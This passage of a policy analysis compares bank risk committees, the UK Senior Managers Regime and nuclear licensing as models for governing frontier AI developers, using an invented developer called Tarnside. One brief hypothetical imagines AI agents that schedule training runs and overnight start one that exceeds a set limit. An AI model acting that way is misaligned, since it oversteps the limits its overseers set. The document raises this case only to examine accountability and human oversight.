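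Regulators have already loosened other parts of bank oversight. In March 2026 the OCC withdrew its guidelines on how banks with at least $100 billion in assets should plan to recover from severe stress, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC rescinds recovery standards for larger banks* (2026). In August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, according to Sanneh's *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* adds that the agencies want less attention to process and documentation. Governance requirements consist largely of process and documentation, so this kind of change can weaken them without altering their text. A later government can weaken a check required by statute, even though the statute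 may protect it from competitive pressure.

### Do risk committees make banks safer?

Many banks set up risk committees before the law required it. Stulz and colleagues collected data on listed American banks from 2003 to 2018, a sample that shrank from 685 to 410 as banks merged. Among those with more than $10 billion in assets, about 20% had a risk committee in 2003. By 2006, 34 of 95 (36%) had one, and from 2009, before Dodd-Frank, more than half did. Early adopters tended to be larger and more complex, and to do more trading.

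This is some evidence against the claim that companies drop checks their rivals lack, at least for a check that costs little. But most large banks had no risk committee when the crisis began. Across banks of all sizes, the share with one rose from 13.7% to 24.5% between 2008 and 2009, when the losses were recent and supervisors may have been pressing for change.

The most encouraging evidence concerns the strength of the people who manage risk. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) built an index of risk management at 72 of the hundred largest American bank holding companies, those with the necessary data. A bank scores higher if its chief risk officer is among its best-paid executives and is paid nearly as much as the chief executive, and if the directors who oversee risk have relevant experience and meet often. Banks that scored higher before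 the crisis had lower tail risk during it, meaning smaller losses on their worst days in the stock market. They also performed better.

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive had better stock returns and returns on equity in the crisis. Having a risk committee made no difference in their main analysis. In a secondary analysis, banks whose committees met more often did better, but having a committee was associated with worse performance. Regulation YY differs slightly from the reporting arrangement that did well in this study, because it requires the chief risk officer to report to both the board and the chief executive.

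Neither study shows what a mandate would do, because the banks had chosen their own arrangements. A cautious chief executive might both pay the risk officer well and avoid bad loans. If so, forcing a reckless bank to copy the arrangement would not make it cautious. The evidence on risk officers is also mixed. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) that banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, risky derivatives.

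Stulz and colleagues tried to get closer to cause and effect. They first compared how the 34 large banks with a risk committee in 2006 and the 61 without one fared from 2007 to 2009, adjusting for size, complexity, capital and types of lending. Across three measures of performance and three of risk, the only clear difference was that the share prices of banks with committees were more volatile. Banks might have created committees because they already saw trouble coming, so the researchers repeated the test using the banks that had committees in 2003. They again found no sign of lower risk.

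Stulz and colleagues then compared each large bank with itself before and after it created a committee, which controls for lasting differences between banks, such as a cautious culture. They separated committees that began by the end of 2010, which they treat as voluntary, from later ones at banks that knew the law would require them. Risk did not fall measurably in either group. The banks in the later group earned a higher return on assets afterwards but a lower return for shareholders, so it is unclear whether their performance improved. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) had earlier compared banks on either side of the $10 billion line. Stulz and colleagues report that this study found no drop in share price volatility at banks that had to create a committee.

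Two other variables were associated with lower risk in both of Stulz and colleagues' tests. One was a high market value compared with the value in the bank's accounts, which a regulator cannot order. The other was more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors do. A capital requirement limits the bank's finances directly, regardless of who sits on its board.

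A competent committee might leave risk unchanged because its job is to help the board take the amount of risk that shareholders want, whereas Congress wanted banks to take less. Stulz and colleagues give the example of a bank whose trading could lose $100 million on a bad day, though nobody knows the exact figure. Without a committee, the directors may believe only that the loss lies between $75 million and $125 million. If a committee checks the calculations and narrows the range to between $90 million and $110 million, the directors may feel confident enough to let traders take more risk.

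The researchers also interviewed 20 committee chairs in 2017, for more than two hours each on average. The chairs rated how often they disagreed with management on risk policy at an average of 1.7, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (the maximum). Managers may anticipate objections and fix problems before a meeting, as some chairs said, or the committees may seldom object. Chairs at banks said regulatory matters took up about half of their meetings. Among those whose boards had to create a committee, only one wanted to return the work to the audit committee if the mandate ended. So banks seem to find the committees useful, or at least tolerable, even though the statistics show no reduction in risk.

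These results do not prove that the mandate was useless. With only 95 large banks, a modest benefit could easily go undetected. Ordinary volatility is also a poor measure of whether a committee would prevent a rare disaster, and preventing rare disasters matters most for frontier AI. But advocates of mandatory risk committees for AI developers cannot cite banks as proof that the committees work. There is better support for the idea that a senior, well-paid risk officer with direct access to the board may do some good, though a law can require the access more easily than the seniority.

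### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and invested much of the money in long-term, government-backed securities. These carried little risk of default, but they lose value when interest rates rise, and depositors then expect higher rates too. The Fed began raising rates quickly in March 2022.

The bank had the structure that Regulation YY requires, at least on paper. Its risk committee included a former under-secretary of the Treasury and a former managing partner of the accounting firm Ernst & Young. But the chief risk officer left in April 2022, and the bank had no successor until around the end of the year. For about eight months it lacked the one executive the rule requires to report to the committee. Regulation YY requires a company to appoint a chief risk officer but sets no deadline for filling a vacancy.

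The vacancy may have mattered less than it seems to, because the committee already knew about the danger. According to Wishnick, when the bank broke one of its own limits on interest rate risk in April 2022, the committee let managers change the limit's specifications instead of ordering them to reduce the risk. The change put the bank officially back within the limit. During the year, the committee also approved the sale of hedges, contracts that would have offset losses if rates kept rising. Selling them raised short-term earnings. Three months before the collapse, it allowed the bank to pay $294 million to its parent company, which wanted to be able to reward shareholders.

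In March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, and regulators closed it the next morning. Rescuing its depositors cost the deposit insurance fund about $16 billion.

In the bank's final year, the committee met much more often than most, and Wishnick thinks it may have fulfilled its duties under Regulation YY. The Fed did not take enforcement action against the bank or its directors over their oversight of these risks. An AI developer's safety committee could fail in much the same way. If a model exceeded a risk threshold, the committee could approve a new way of measuring the risk and record the decision in its minutes.

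In April 2023, Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. It shows that in May 2022 Fed examiners told the bank to correct its board oversight, risk management and internal audit immediately. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Barr blamed the bank's directors and managers for mismanaging its risks, and the Fed's own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. The supervisors were still preparing an enforcement action when the bank collapsed.

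One failure is enough to show that a board can have expert directors, frequent meetings and plenty of warnings, and still approve the decisions that ruin the company. It cannot show how often committees fail, because a committee that stops a bad decision rarely makes the news.

### Wells Fargo

The Wells Fargo case shows that a regulator can make a bank's growth conditional on its governance. Under pressure to meet sales targets, the bank's employees opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank paid $185 million in September 2016 to settle with regulators and the city of Los Angeles. It had a risk committee and a chief risk officer throughout the later years of the misconduct.

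The independent directors' investigation, published in April 2017, explains part of the failure. The risk manager in the division that ran the branches answered mainly to the division's head, whose sales targets were the problem. The board learned only from the settlement that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over these practices. Having the chief risk officer report to the board is of little use if the officer cannot get reliable information from the rest of the company.

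In February 2018 the Fed barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk management. The bank had to submit plans for a more effective board and better controls, carry them out after the Fed approved them, and commission an independent review. It also agreed to replace four directors that year. The Fed relaxed the cap once, in 2020, so that the bank could lend to small businesses during the pandemic, and lifted it in June 2025.

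Each year of poor governance under the cap left Wells Fargo further behind, because it could not expand as its competitors did. JPMorgan Chase had about $2.5 trillion in assets when the cap began, and Wishnick puts the figure at $4.2 trillion in September 2024. In the game between two developers, a company could not pay off this penalty like a fine and carry on as before. The equivalent for an AI developer might be a limit on the computing power it could use for training until it repaired its governance.

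Still, the cap came more than a year after the settlement and long after the misconduct began. It punished a failure to protect customers, so it is little evidence of whether better governance prevents a catastrophe. It may have lasted seven years because the Fed insisted on real change, or because nobody could say precisely what repaired governance looked like. The Fed could impose such a sanction only because it already had the authority to limit the company's size and had staff who could judge its progress.

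### What AI developers would lack

The parts of the bank rules that would be easiest to apply to AI developers are the independent chair, the written record and the risk officer's direct reporting line to the board. A developer could adopt them without knowing how to measure the danger from its models. Making the committee effective is harder, because AI developers lack three things that banks have.

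A regulator can check a bank's capital ratio, which compares its capital with its assets, and order the bank to raise more capital even if the risk committee has approved everything. Capital also absorbs losses when the committee is wrong. An AI developer can hold money to pay for damage, but that money can't reverse the release of a dangerous model if anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make the model work.

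Bank risk committees can also check a forecast of defaults against what happened to similar loans, because banks have made loans for centuries. Even so, Stulz and colleagues point out that banks have common rules for accounting but not for measuring risk. AI developers have far less evidence about the gravest risks, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon, because the aim is that these never happen. Directors would depend on the judgement of the safety staff and on tests whose value is disputed. A breached limit would therefore be easier to explain away than it was at Silicon Valley Bank, where interest rates soon exposed the error.

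Large banks also have resident examiners, the precedent that Amodei cites for embedded evaluators. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) found that banks that receive more attention from supervisors take less risk. Many of the chairs whom Stulz and colleagues interviewed dealt directly with examiners, so examiners could influence the committee without going through the chief executive. A law that required AI developers to have risk committees but not resident examiners would copy the part of bank regulation that has weaker evidence behind it.

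Two years is a reasonable period for a growing bank to find directors and hire a risk officer, but a frontier developer can train and release several generations of models in that time. An AI law would also have to apply much sooner after a company crossed the threshold, or begin to apply while the company was still approaching it.

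## Named personal responsibility: the UK Senior Managers Regime

The Federal Reserve took no enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank's directors for how they oversaw the risks that led to its failure. A committee decides as a group, so each member can blame the others. British politicians faced the same problem after the 2008 crisis. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of both Houses, concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". It wanted regulators to assign each important responsibility to a named person.

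Parliament passed the law that December. The resulting Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since March 2016, to insurers since December 2018 and to about 48,000 other financial firms since December 2019. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run the regime. The PRA, which is part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets.

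### From a job title to a personal duty

The PRA's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026) lists the roles under the regime, which include the chief executive, the heads of finance, risk, internal audit and operations, and the chairs of the board and its main committees. Whoever holds an executive role should be the most senior person responsible for that area, so a bank can't protect the boss by naming a deputy instead. Two people of equal rank may share a role, but each is then accountable for all of it.

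A candidate needs a regulator's approval before taking up one of these roles. The bank must first check that the person is honest, competent and financially sound, and the regulator then applies the same test. In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, according to its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA interviewed about 5% of candidates and had never formally rejected one. Firms can withdraw an application if they expect a refusal, but they withdrew only 98 that year, about 7% of the number submitted, and probably withdrew some of those for other reasons.

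Each senior manager also has a statement of responsibilities. It covers duties that the regulators require every bank to assign to someone, any other areas the manager runs, and large temporary projects such as replacing a computer system. The PRA suggests up to 300 words on each responsibility and objects to statements that read like generic job descriptions. The bank then combines the statements into a single map of who is responsible for what, which makes gaps easier to spot. The map also includes reporting lines, the decisions reserved for the board, and the reasons for sharing any responsibility.

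The legal force comes from the duty of responsibility. To discipline a manager under it, the regulator has to show four things:

1. The person was a senior manager.
2. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
3. The person was responsible for the activity in which this happened.
4. The person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop it.

The PRA judges those steps by what the manager knew or ought to have known at the time, so ignorance is not automatically a defence. It can use minutes, emails and recorded telephone calls as evidence. Managers may delegate work, but they must choose the arrangement sensibly and keep monitoring it.

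Separate conduct rules apply to nearly all staff, who must act with integrity, take care and be open with regulators. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to control their areas and disclose anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear. A person can break these rules even if the firm has done nothing wrong.

Some employees below the senior managers could do serious harm, such as traders who take large risks. The firm, rather than the regulators, certifies each year that they are fit for their work. It must also ask previous employers for references covering six years, which makes it harder for someone with a bad record to move quietly to another bank.

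The regime also deals with vacancies like the one at Silicon Valley Bank. If a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a stand-in can serve without approval, but the firm must apply for approval of a replacement within 12 weeks.

### The reversed burden of proof

The 2013 law was originally much harsher. If a bank broke a rule, the manager responsible for that area would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. Lawyers called this the presumption of responsibility. In October 2015 the government announced that it would drop the presumption, which never took effect. Yonge, Howse and Harding called the decision a "surprising u-turn" in *New UK Regime to Strengthen Senior Management Accountability*. The regulator now has to prove the fourth point as well as the other three.

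The difference matters most when the records are poor. Suppose a bank's system fails and nobody can find evidence that the responsible manager reviewed it beforehand. The lack of evidence would have counted against the manager under the original law, but under the present law it makes the regulator's case harder.

The argument for reversing the burden of proof is stronger in one respect for AI developers, because a new regulator would know far less about how a model was built than the people who built it. But a presumption of guilt is severe for someone who could lose a career, particularly when experts disagree about which precautions work. A less drastic law could require managers to record their reasons for a major decision when they make it, and make failure to do so an offence in itself. The regulator would still have to prove that the decision was unreasonable, but it could use the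 record as evidence.

### Evidence that the regime works

The PRA's evaluation is the most detailed study of the early years. It drew on regulatory data, interviews, and a voluntary survey in early 2020 of 140 banks and insurers, 120 of which replied. Of the senior managers who answered, 94% thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96% of the teams that administer it. A smaller share, 83%, saw an improvement in their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues.

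Those figures are less impressive than they look, because regulated firms were telling their regulator what they thought of its rules. The PRA itself advised caution, and Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample was less than a tenth of the 1,500 firms the PRA oversees. The Banking Standards Board, an independent body, asked bank employees whether their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and the share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. That result is more believable, since employees had less reason to flatter anyone. But the regime began at every British bank on the same day, so there is no comparison group to show whether it caused the rise. None of these surveys measured whether banks became safer, which is the test that Stulz and colleagues applied to American risk committees.

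Supervisors seem to find the regime useful in ordinary work. About 70% of those the PRA surveyed internally in 2019 said it had helped them hold individuals to account, and in letters to banks they increasingly asked which manager would fix a problem. Regulators rarely punish managers under it. Between January 2016 and late 2020, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, and the cases it had brought by then mostly concerned breaches of older standards. The FCA had opened 34 investigations by September 2020, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. The numbers may be low because managers became more careful, or because regulators struggled to prove cases.

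That one fine was on Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, who had tried in 2016 to find out who wrote an anonymous letter criticising a senior recruit. The FCA and PRA together fined him about £642,000 in 2018, and he kept his job. The FCA later banned him from senior roles for "recklessly" misleading it about his links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban but cut the accompanying fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million (Umesh, 2026, *FCA seeks stronger powers to raise fines on individuals*). Both cases concerned Staley's own conduct, so the regulators did not have to trace a failure inside the bank to the person in charge of it.

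The TSB case shows that regulators can use the regime to penalise a named executive for a technical decision, although the process was slow and the fine modest. In April 2018 the bank moved its customer records to a new computer platform, and many customers could not use their accounts. A company owned by TSB's Spanish parent had built the platform with the help of many subcontractors. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the outsourcing arrangement. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) found that he had breached a conduct rule by not taking reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised the arrangement properly. He had relied too readily on the supplier's assurance that it was ready. The PRA fined him £81,620 in April 2023, five years after the failure. TSB itself had already paid £48.65 million in fines.

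### A lighter regime after 2026

In July 2025 the Treasury and both regulators consulted on loosening the rules. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) gives the outcome. The three bodies want to halve the burden on firms. The government plans to take the certification rules out of statute and leave the regulators to write their own, because firms complained that yearly certificates had become a formality. It will also repeal the detailed statutory provisions on statements of responsibilities, and let firms make some senior appointments by notifying the regulator, without having the candidate vetted first. Managers appointed this way would keep the same personal duties. These changes need an act of Parliament.

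In April 2026, the regulators made the changes they could make on their own, which they expect to remove nearly 15% of certification roles (Brusnahan, *FCA and PRA streamline and simplify senior managers regime*). In October they proposed a large cut in the number of roles that need enhanced checks, and the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) presents this cut as support for growth. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings that notification could let in unsuitable people.

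The government has kept the duty of responsibility throughout. After a decade, it apparently values this personal duty more than the certification requirements. An AI law could begin with the duty, the statements of responsibilities and the responsibilities map, for perhaps a dozen people at each developer, and leave out certification of other staff until there was evidence for it.

### Similar laws elsewhere

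Australia introduced a regime for bank executives in 2018 and replaced it with the broader Financial Accountability Regime, which has covered banks since March 2024. Firms register their accountable executives with the regulators, who don't approve them individually. The largest firms also file statements and maps of executives' responsibilities. Companies must defer part of an executive's bonus for at least four years, so they can withhold it if a problem emerges late. Ireland's Senior Executive Accountability Regime began in July 2024 and is closer to the British one, with prior approval of executives and a duty to take reasonable steps. The Irish law also lets the central bank pursue an individual without first proving a case against the firm.

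The United States uses personal responsibility more narrowly. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 302 requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify, with every quarterly and annual report, that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud by people with a significant role in them. A separate section makes it a crime to certify a financial report knowing it is false.

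An AI version of section 302 might have the chief executive certify the risk report for each new model. That would be easy to administer and would stop the chief executive from claiming not to have read the report. But the certificate would cover only the report, so an executive could truthfully certify that a model had failed several tests and then release it. The British duty covers the decision to release the model.

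### A map for an AI developer

Suppose a law applied the British approach to Tarnside, an invented frontier developer. Its map might include the following entries.

| Decision or task | Who answers for it | What that person has to ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Head of research | The plan says which test results will pause the run |
| Using a new model inside the company | Chief technology officer | Safety tests come first, and the model has access only to what it needs |
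| Releasing a model | Chief executive | The board's safety committee has seen the head of safety's written opinion |
| Keeping the weights secure | Chief security officer | Only approved people and machines can copy them |
| Reporting incidents | Head of safety | Reports reach the regulator complete and on time |

Just filling in the table would force Tarnside to settle some awkward matters. A model can spread through a company without anyone deciding to launch it, so internal use may previously have been no one's responsibility. The map also names the chief executive as responsible for release. The head of safety can object to a release but can't stop it, so naming them instead would put the blame on someone who lacked the power to prevent it.

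Suppose the law requires developers to restrict copying of model weights. In March the head of research asks the chief security officer to exempt one group of computers for 30 days so that a training run can finish. The security officer agrees, but nobody restores the restriction when the 30 days end. In August a contractor copies the weights from those computers.

The regulator applies the four points to the security chief. She is a senior manager, Tarnside has broken the rule, and the map makes her responsible for the security of the weights. The records show that she approved an exemption with an end date and never checked whether it had ended. A security chief could reasonably be expected to check, so the regulator can probably discipline her.

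If she had instead emailed the chief executive in May to say that the exemption had expired and the restriction must come back, and he had told her to wait until after the next release, she would have a good defence, although the regulator might ask why she did not go to the board. The chief executive is a senior manager too, so he would have to explain why he overruled her. The most useful thing the regime could do for a governance check is to give an officer a personal reason to put an objection in writing and the chief executive a personal reason to take it seriously before anything goes wrong.

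The example assumes that a law restricts copying model weights. Without one, Tarnside would have committed no breach for which a manager could be held responsible under the duty of responsibility. A requirement to name responsible people therefore only works alongside other legal duties on the developer, though a general duty to control severe risks might be enough.

An AI law would also need a shorter filing deadline. The PRA's April 2026 text gives a bank up to six months to submit a revised statement after a significant change, though the bank should update its internal records sooner. Tarnside might reorganise its safety team and release two models in that time.

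### A founder who decides by text message

Suppose Tarnside's founder holds no executive post but messages an engineer one evening with an instruction to release a model that the safety staff want to delay. The map names the chief executive, who learns of the release the next morning.

The British rules partly address this. One of the listed roles covers people who hold large stakes in a firm, known as its controllers, if they exercise significant influence over how it runs its regulated business. The founder might therefore need approval as a senior manager. The PRA can also look beyond the statements and the map, because who actually managed an activity is a question of fact.

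The named chief executive cannot avoid punishment by saying that somebody else was really in charge. In October 2026 the FCA banned Jeffrey Dawkins, the former head of Vector Wealth, for dishonestly acting as a front for a disqualified director who was using the company to sell high-risk bonds. It also fined him almost £270,000, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA bans and fines ex-CEO after misconduct led to £4m losses* (2026). The risk of a similar penalty gives Tarnside's chief executive a reason to forbid releases that bypass the proper procedure. But the founder may be able to dismiss a chief executive who tries, and if the order to bypass the procedure came by telephone, the regulator may never prove who gave it.

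### Decisions that nobody made

A harder case arises when Tarnside has handed a decision to AI systems. Suppose agents schedule its training runs, and overnight they start one that exceeds a limit. The PRA expects to approve individual people, so an AI system cannot hold a listed role, and the head of research remains responsible. It is less clear what counts as reasonable steps. If the agents make several thousand decisions a night, nobody can review them all. The head of research could limit what the agents may do, require human approval for large runs, inspect a sample of decisions and make sure that someone can stop the system. The regulator would have to judge these controls as a whole instead of any single approval.

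British financial regulators are starting to face this problem at firms that use AI. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) describes a review led by FCA executive director Sheldon Mills and published in July 2026. The review recommends that the FCA monitor the move to autonomous systems and adapt its rules. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) quotes the review's judgement that the overall framework "remains sound" and notes that the FCA plans no separate AI rulebook.

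The review distinguishes five levels of autonomy, according to Curvestone, a software company. The Senior Managers Regime works well while AI supports human decisions, but comes under strain when the AI prepares or carries out actions and the human only approves or observes. CMS's *The Mills Review* likewise reports that the rules will need adapting as firms delegate more to AI. The lawyer David Rundle wrote in November that the FCA's findings on good practice with AI do little to clarify what it expects (Rundle, *AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, 2026). Frontier developers are likely to reach the higher levels of autonomy before most banks do, so lawmakers could not simply copy the phrase "reasonable steps" into an AI law and wait for financial cases to define it.

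### Scapegoats, caution and recruitment

Critics of personal responsibility worry that companies or regulators will pick a scapegoat. The TSB case partly supports them, because a specialist paid the fine and the chief executive did not. The rule that the role-holder must be the most senior person in the area reduces this danger, and the PRA can pursue several managers over one failure. But a case is easier to prove against the executive who handled the failed system than against one who set the deadline. For an AI developer, the best protection is to make the chief executive personally responsible for release, as on Tarnside's map.

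Another objection is that frightened managers make defensive decisions. Half of the firms in the PRA's survey thought that the regime had increased risk aversion in the industry. This is a drawback for a bank that wants to lend more, but a law for AI developers would partly aim to make them more cautious before a release, because people outside the company bear much of the harm. Not all defensive behaviour is useful, however. Some firms said that the extra risk aversion came from uncertainty about what they had to document, and an anxious security chief might refuse to admit outside evaluators because she would be held responsible for a leak.

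Recruitment could be a more serious difficulty for AI. In the same survey, 83% of firms said the regime had not made any senior role hard to fill, but some interviewees had trouble attracting technology specialists from outside finance. Several firms told HM Treasury that individual accountability deterred foreign candidates, especially Americans. Frontier developers recruit from a small, largely American group, whose members could take well-paid jobs that the law does not list as senior roles. But if the law covered every frontier developer, a candidate for head of safety could not avoid personal responsibility by joining a rival. This is one of the better arguments for a mandate over a voluntary scheme.

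### Personal liability for AI executives

Some people want to go further than a duty to take reasonable steps. Tsetis (2026) argues in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that executives can make billions from decisions that endanger the public while risking nothing themselves. Tsetis, who co-founded a hair-growth supplement company and has invested in Anthropic and xAI, would hold leaders personally liable if they release systems they know are seriously dangerous, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators. He leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

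Tsetis says that responsibility for his supplements kept him awake at night and made him look for risks that were not on any checklist. American food and drug law is strict about personal responsibility. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a national supermarket chain over rats in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, not that he intended it.

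When liability depends on what executives knew, they have a reason not to hear warnings. The Park rule and the British duty avoid this problem. Under the British test, the regulator can ask what an executive ought to have known, so staying away from the safety team offers less protection. The Park rule goes further, perhaps too far for AI, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a frontier model is safe, whereas companies know how to keep rats out of a warehouse. Tsetis accepts that executives should not be punished for every failure.

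Abarca's fine would also be too small to deter the founder of a frontier developer. According to Umesh, the FCA proposed in June 2026 to give itself the power to raise fines that would otherwise not deter, including for people with low reported income and large assets. Many founders fit that description, and a ban would hurt them more than a fine. The FCA can ban people from work connected with the regulated activities of financial firms, including jobs that need no individual approval. Developing AI models is not a regulated activity, so legislators would have to create a similar power and define the work it covered.

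## Fitness to hold a licence: nuclear operators

Britain's financial regulators vet the people who run a bank, and nuclear regulators vet the company as well. In the United States and the United Kingdom, running a power reactor without a licence is illegal, and an applicant must show that the reactor is safe and that the company is competent and sound. A fitness test is a regulator's judgement of whether a person or company is fit to hold a role, a stake or a licence. A licence condition is a duty the company must keep meeting to retain its permission to operate.

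### What an American licence requires of the company

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act lets the NRC demand information about an applicant's technical and financial qualifications, character and citizenship. Part 50 of the NRC's regulations sets out the detailed requirements.

To qualify technically, a company needs enough trained and experienced staff and an organisation that can make use of them. The people at the reactor's controls must also take an exam for individual licences. An appendix to Part 50 covers the quality assurance staff, who check that work on the plant meets its standards. They must report to managers senior enough to give them real authority, and be independent enough of cost and schedule when either conflicts with safety.

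The financial test exists because a company short of money may skimp on maintenance. According to an NRC fact sheet, a traditional electric utility generally needs no further review of its ability to pay for operations. For other owners, the agency examines their sources of revenue and five years of projected operating costs. It also checks that the owner can pay to dismantle the plant after it closes.

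The Act also bars the NRC from licensing a reactor to a company if it has reason to believe that a foreign entity owns, controls or dominates the company. In 2012 an NRC licensing board ruled that the company planning a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland was ineligible because the French utility EDF owned all of it. Congress loosened the bar in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, and NRC's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) lists 37 countries whose governments, companies and citizens can now qualify. The Commission must still find that a licence would not harm national security or public safety. This ownership requirement mostly concerns nationality, so it does not screen out reckless American owners.

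A licensed company can't avoid these tests by selling itself to an unsuitable buyer. Under section 50.80, in eCFR's *Transfer of licenses*, nobody may transfer a licence, or control of the company that holds it, without the Commission's written consent. An application for consent must cover the new holder's technical and financial qualifications. Financial regulators vet new controlling shareholders in a similar way. If a rule like this had applied to AI, SpaceX would have needed a regulator's consent to take over xAI.

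Section 50.7 forbids a licence holder or its contractors to dismiss or otherwise punish employees for raising safety concerns. The NRC can fine a company that does so or suspend its licence. The Department of Labor handles the employee's claim and can order reinstatement and back pay.

Part 26 of the regulations has a confusingly similar name, "fitness for duty". It covers drug and alcohol testing and limits on working hours, so that nobody runs a reactor while impaired or exhausted. It has no bearing on whether the company is fit to hold a licence.

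### Condition 36 in the United Kingdom

A company that passed a fitness test may later cut its safety department in half. British nuclear law addresses this directly. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses an applicant's organisational capability before it grants a site licence, as its *Licensing nuclear installations* sets out. Every licence then carries a standard set of conditions. *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions*, published by ONR's predecessor at HSE, states that breaching one is a criminal offence.

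Condition 36 requires the company to keep enough money and people to run the site safely, and to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. ONR's *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors, explains how this works. The company first works out a "nuclear baseline", the roles and skills it needs to stay in control of safety. When managers propose a reorganisation, they classify it by how much harm it could do if it went wrong, and write a justification that is more thorough for riskier changes. They send this to ONR where appropriate. ONR can order the company to halt the change and not resume it without ONR's consent.

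Under the guide, inspectors look for evasions such as "salami slicing", in which managers split a large change into small ones that each seem harmless. They check changes to the board and the executive team as well as to staff on the site. They also have to confirm that people can do the jobs they hold, because filling the posts is not enough.

Such a condition might have applied when OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Under a version of condition 36, OpenAI would have had to explain beforehand who would do the work instead. A regulator could not have stopped the leaders from resigning, but it could have stopped OpenAI from disbanding the team until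 the company had a good answer.

Condition 36 would be harder to apply to AI because nobody knows how many safety researchers a frontier developer needs, or of what kind. A nuclear operator can derive the roles it needs from its safety case, the detailed argument that the plant is safe. Without an equivalent, an AI regulator would often have little basis for rejecting a reorganisation, though it could still require the company to give its reasons before acting. The rule could also delay changes for the better. Under a strict version, Anthropic might have had to finish the paperwork before it moved staff to safety projects in November 2026.

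### The Three Mile Island restart

The longest American examination of a nuclear company's fitness followed the partial meltdown of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Unit 1 was undamaged and already shut for refuelling. That July the NRC ordered it to stay shut, partly because it was concerned about whether Metropolitan Edison, which ran both units, was capable of managing a reactor.

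NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985), the decision that eventually let Unit 1 restart, records what the commissioners asked. On competence, they wanted to know three things:

1. Did the company have enough staff and resources, and the right organisation, to run Unit 1 safely?
2. Had the accident revealed management failings that the company needed to fix first?
3. Could it run Unit 1 while cleaning up Unit 2?

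Integrity was harder to define. The commissioners considered only conduct rationally connected to running a plant safely, such as the company's candour, its willingness to follow the rules and its acceptance of responsibility. They looked for patterns instead of judging each act separately, and gave the company credit for correcting mistakes.

The commissioners had hoped that the licensing board, which heard the evidence, would decide within a year. It found in the company's favour on management in August 1981, but NRC staff had just discovered that two senior operators had cheated in their licence exams, and the board reopened the hearing. Harold Hartman, a former Unit 2 operator, alleged that staff there had falsified leak tests before the accident. Prosecutors charged Metropolitan Edison over the tests, and in February 1984 it pleaded guilty to one count and did not contest six others.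 Richard Parks, an engineer with the contractor Bechtel, said he suffered reprisals for reporting that managers were ignoring safety procedures in the Unit 2 cleanup. The Department of Labor upheld his complaint.

The company changed a great deal in the meantime. In January 1982 its parent, General Public Utilities, gave both units to a new subsidiary, GPU Nuclear, that ran only nuclear plants. By 1984 about 915 people worked full time on Unit 1, up from 315 before the accident, and the training staff had grown from seven to 55. Eight of the twelve most senior people had joined since the accident. In November 1983 GPU Nuclear replaced its president and promised to add three outside directors. They would form a Nuclear Safety and Compliance Committee with its own staff, and would report on the plants to the NRC and the public.

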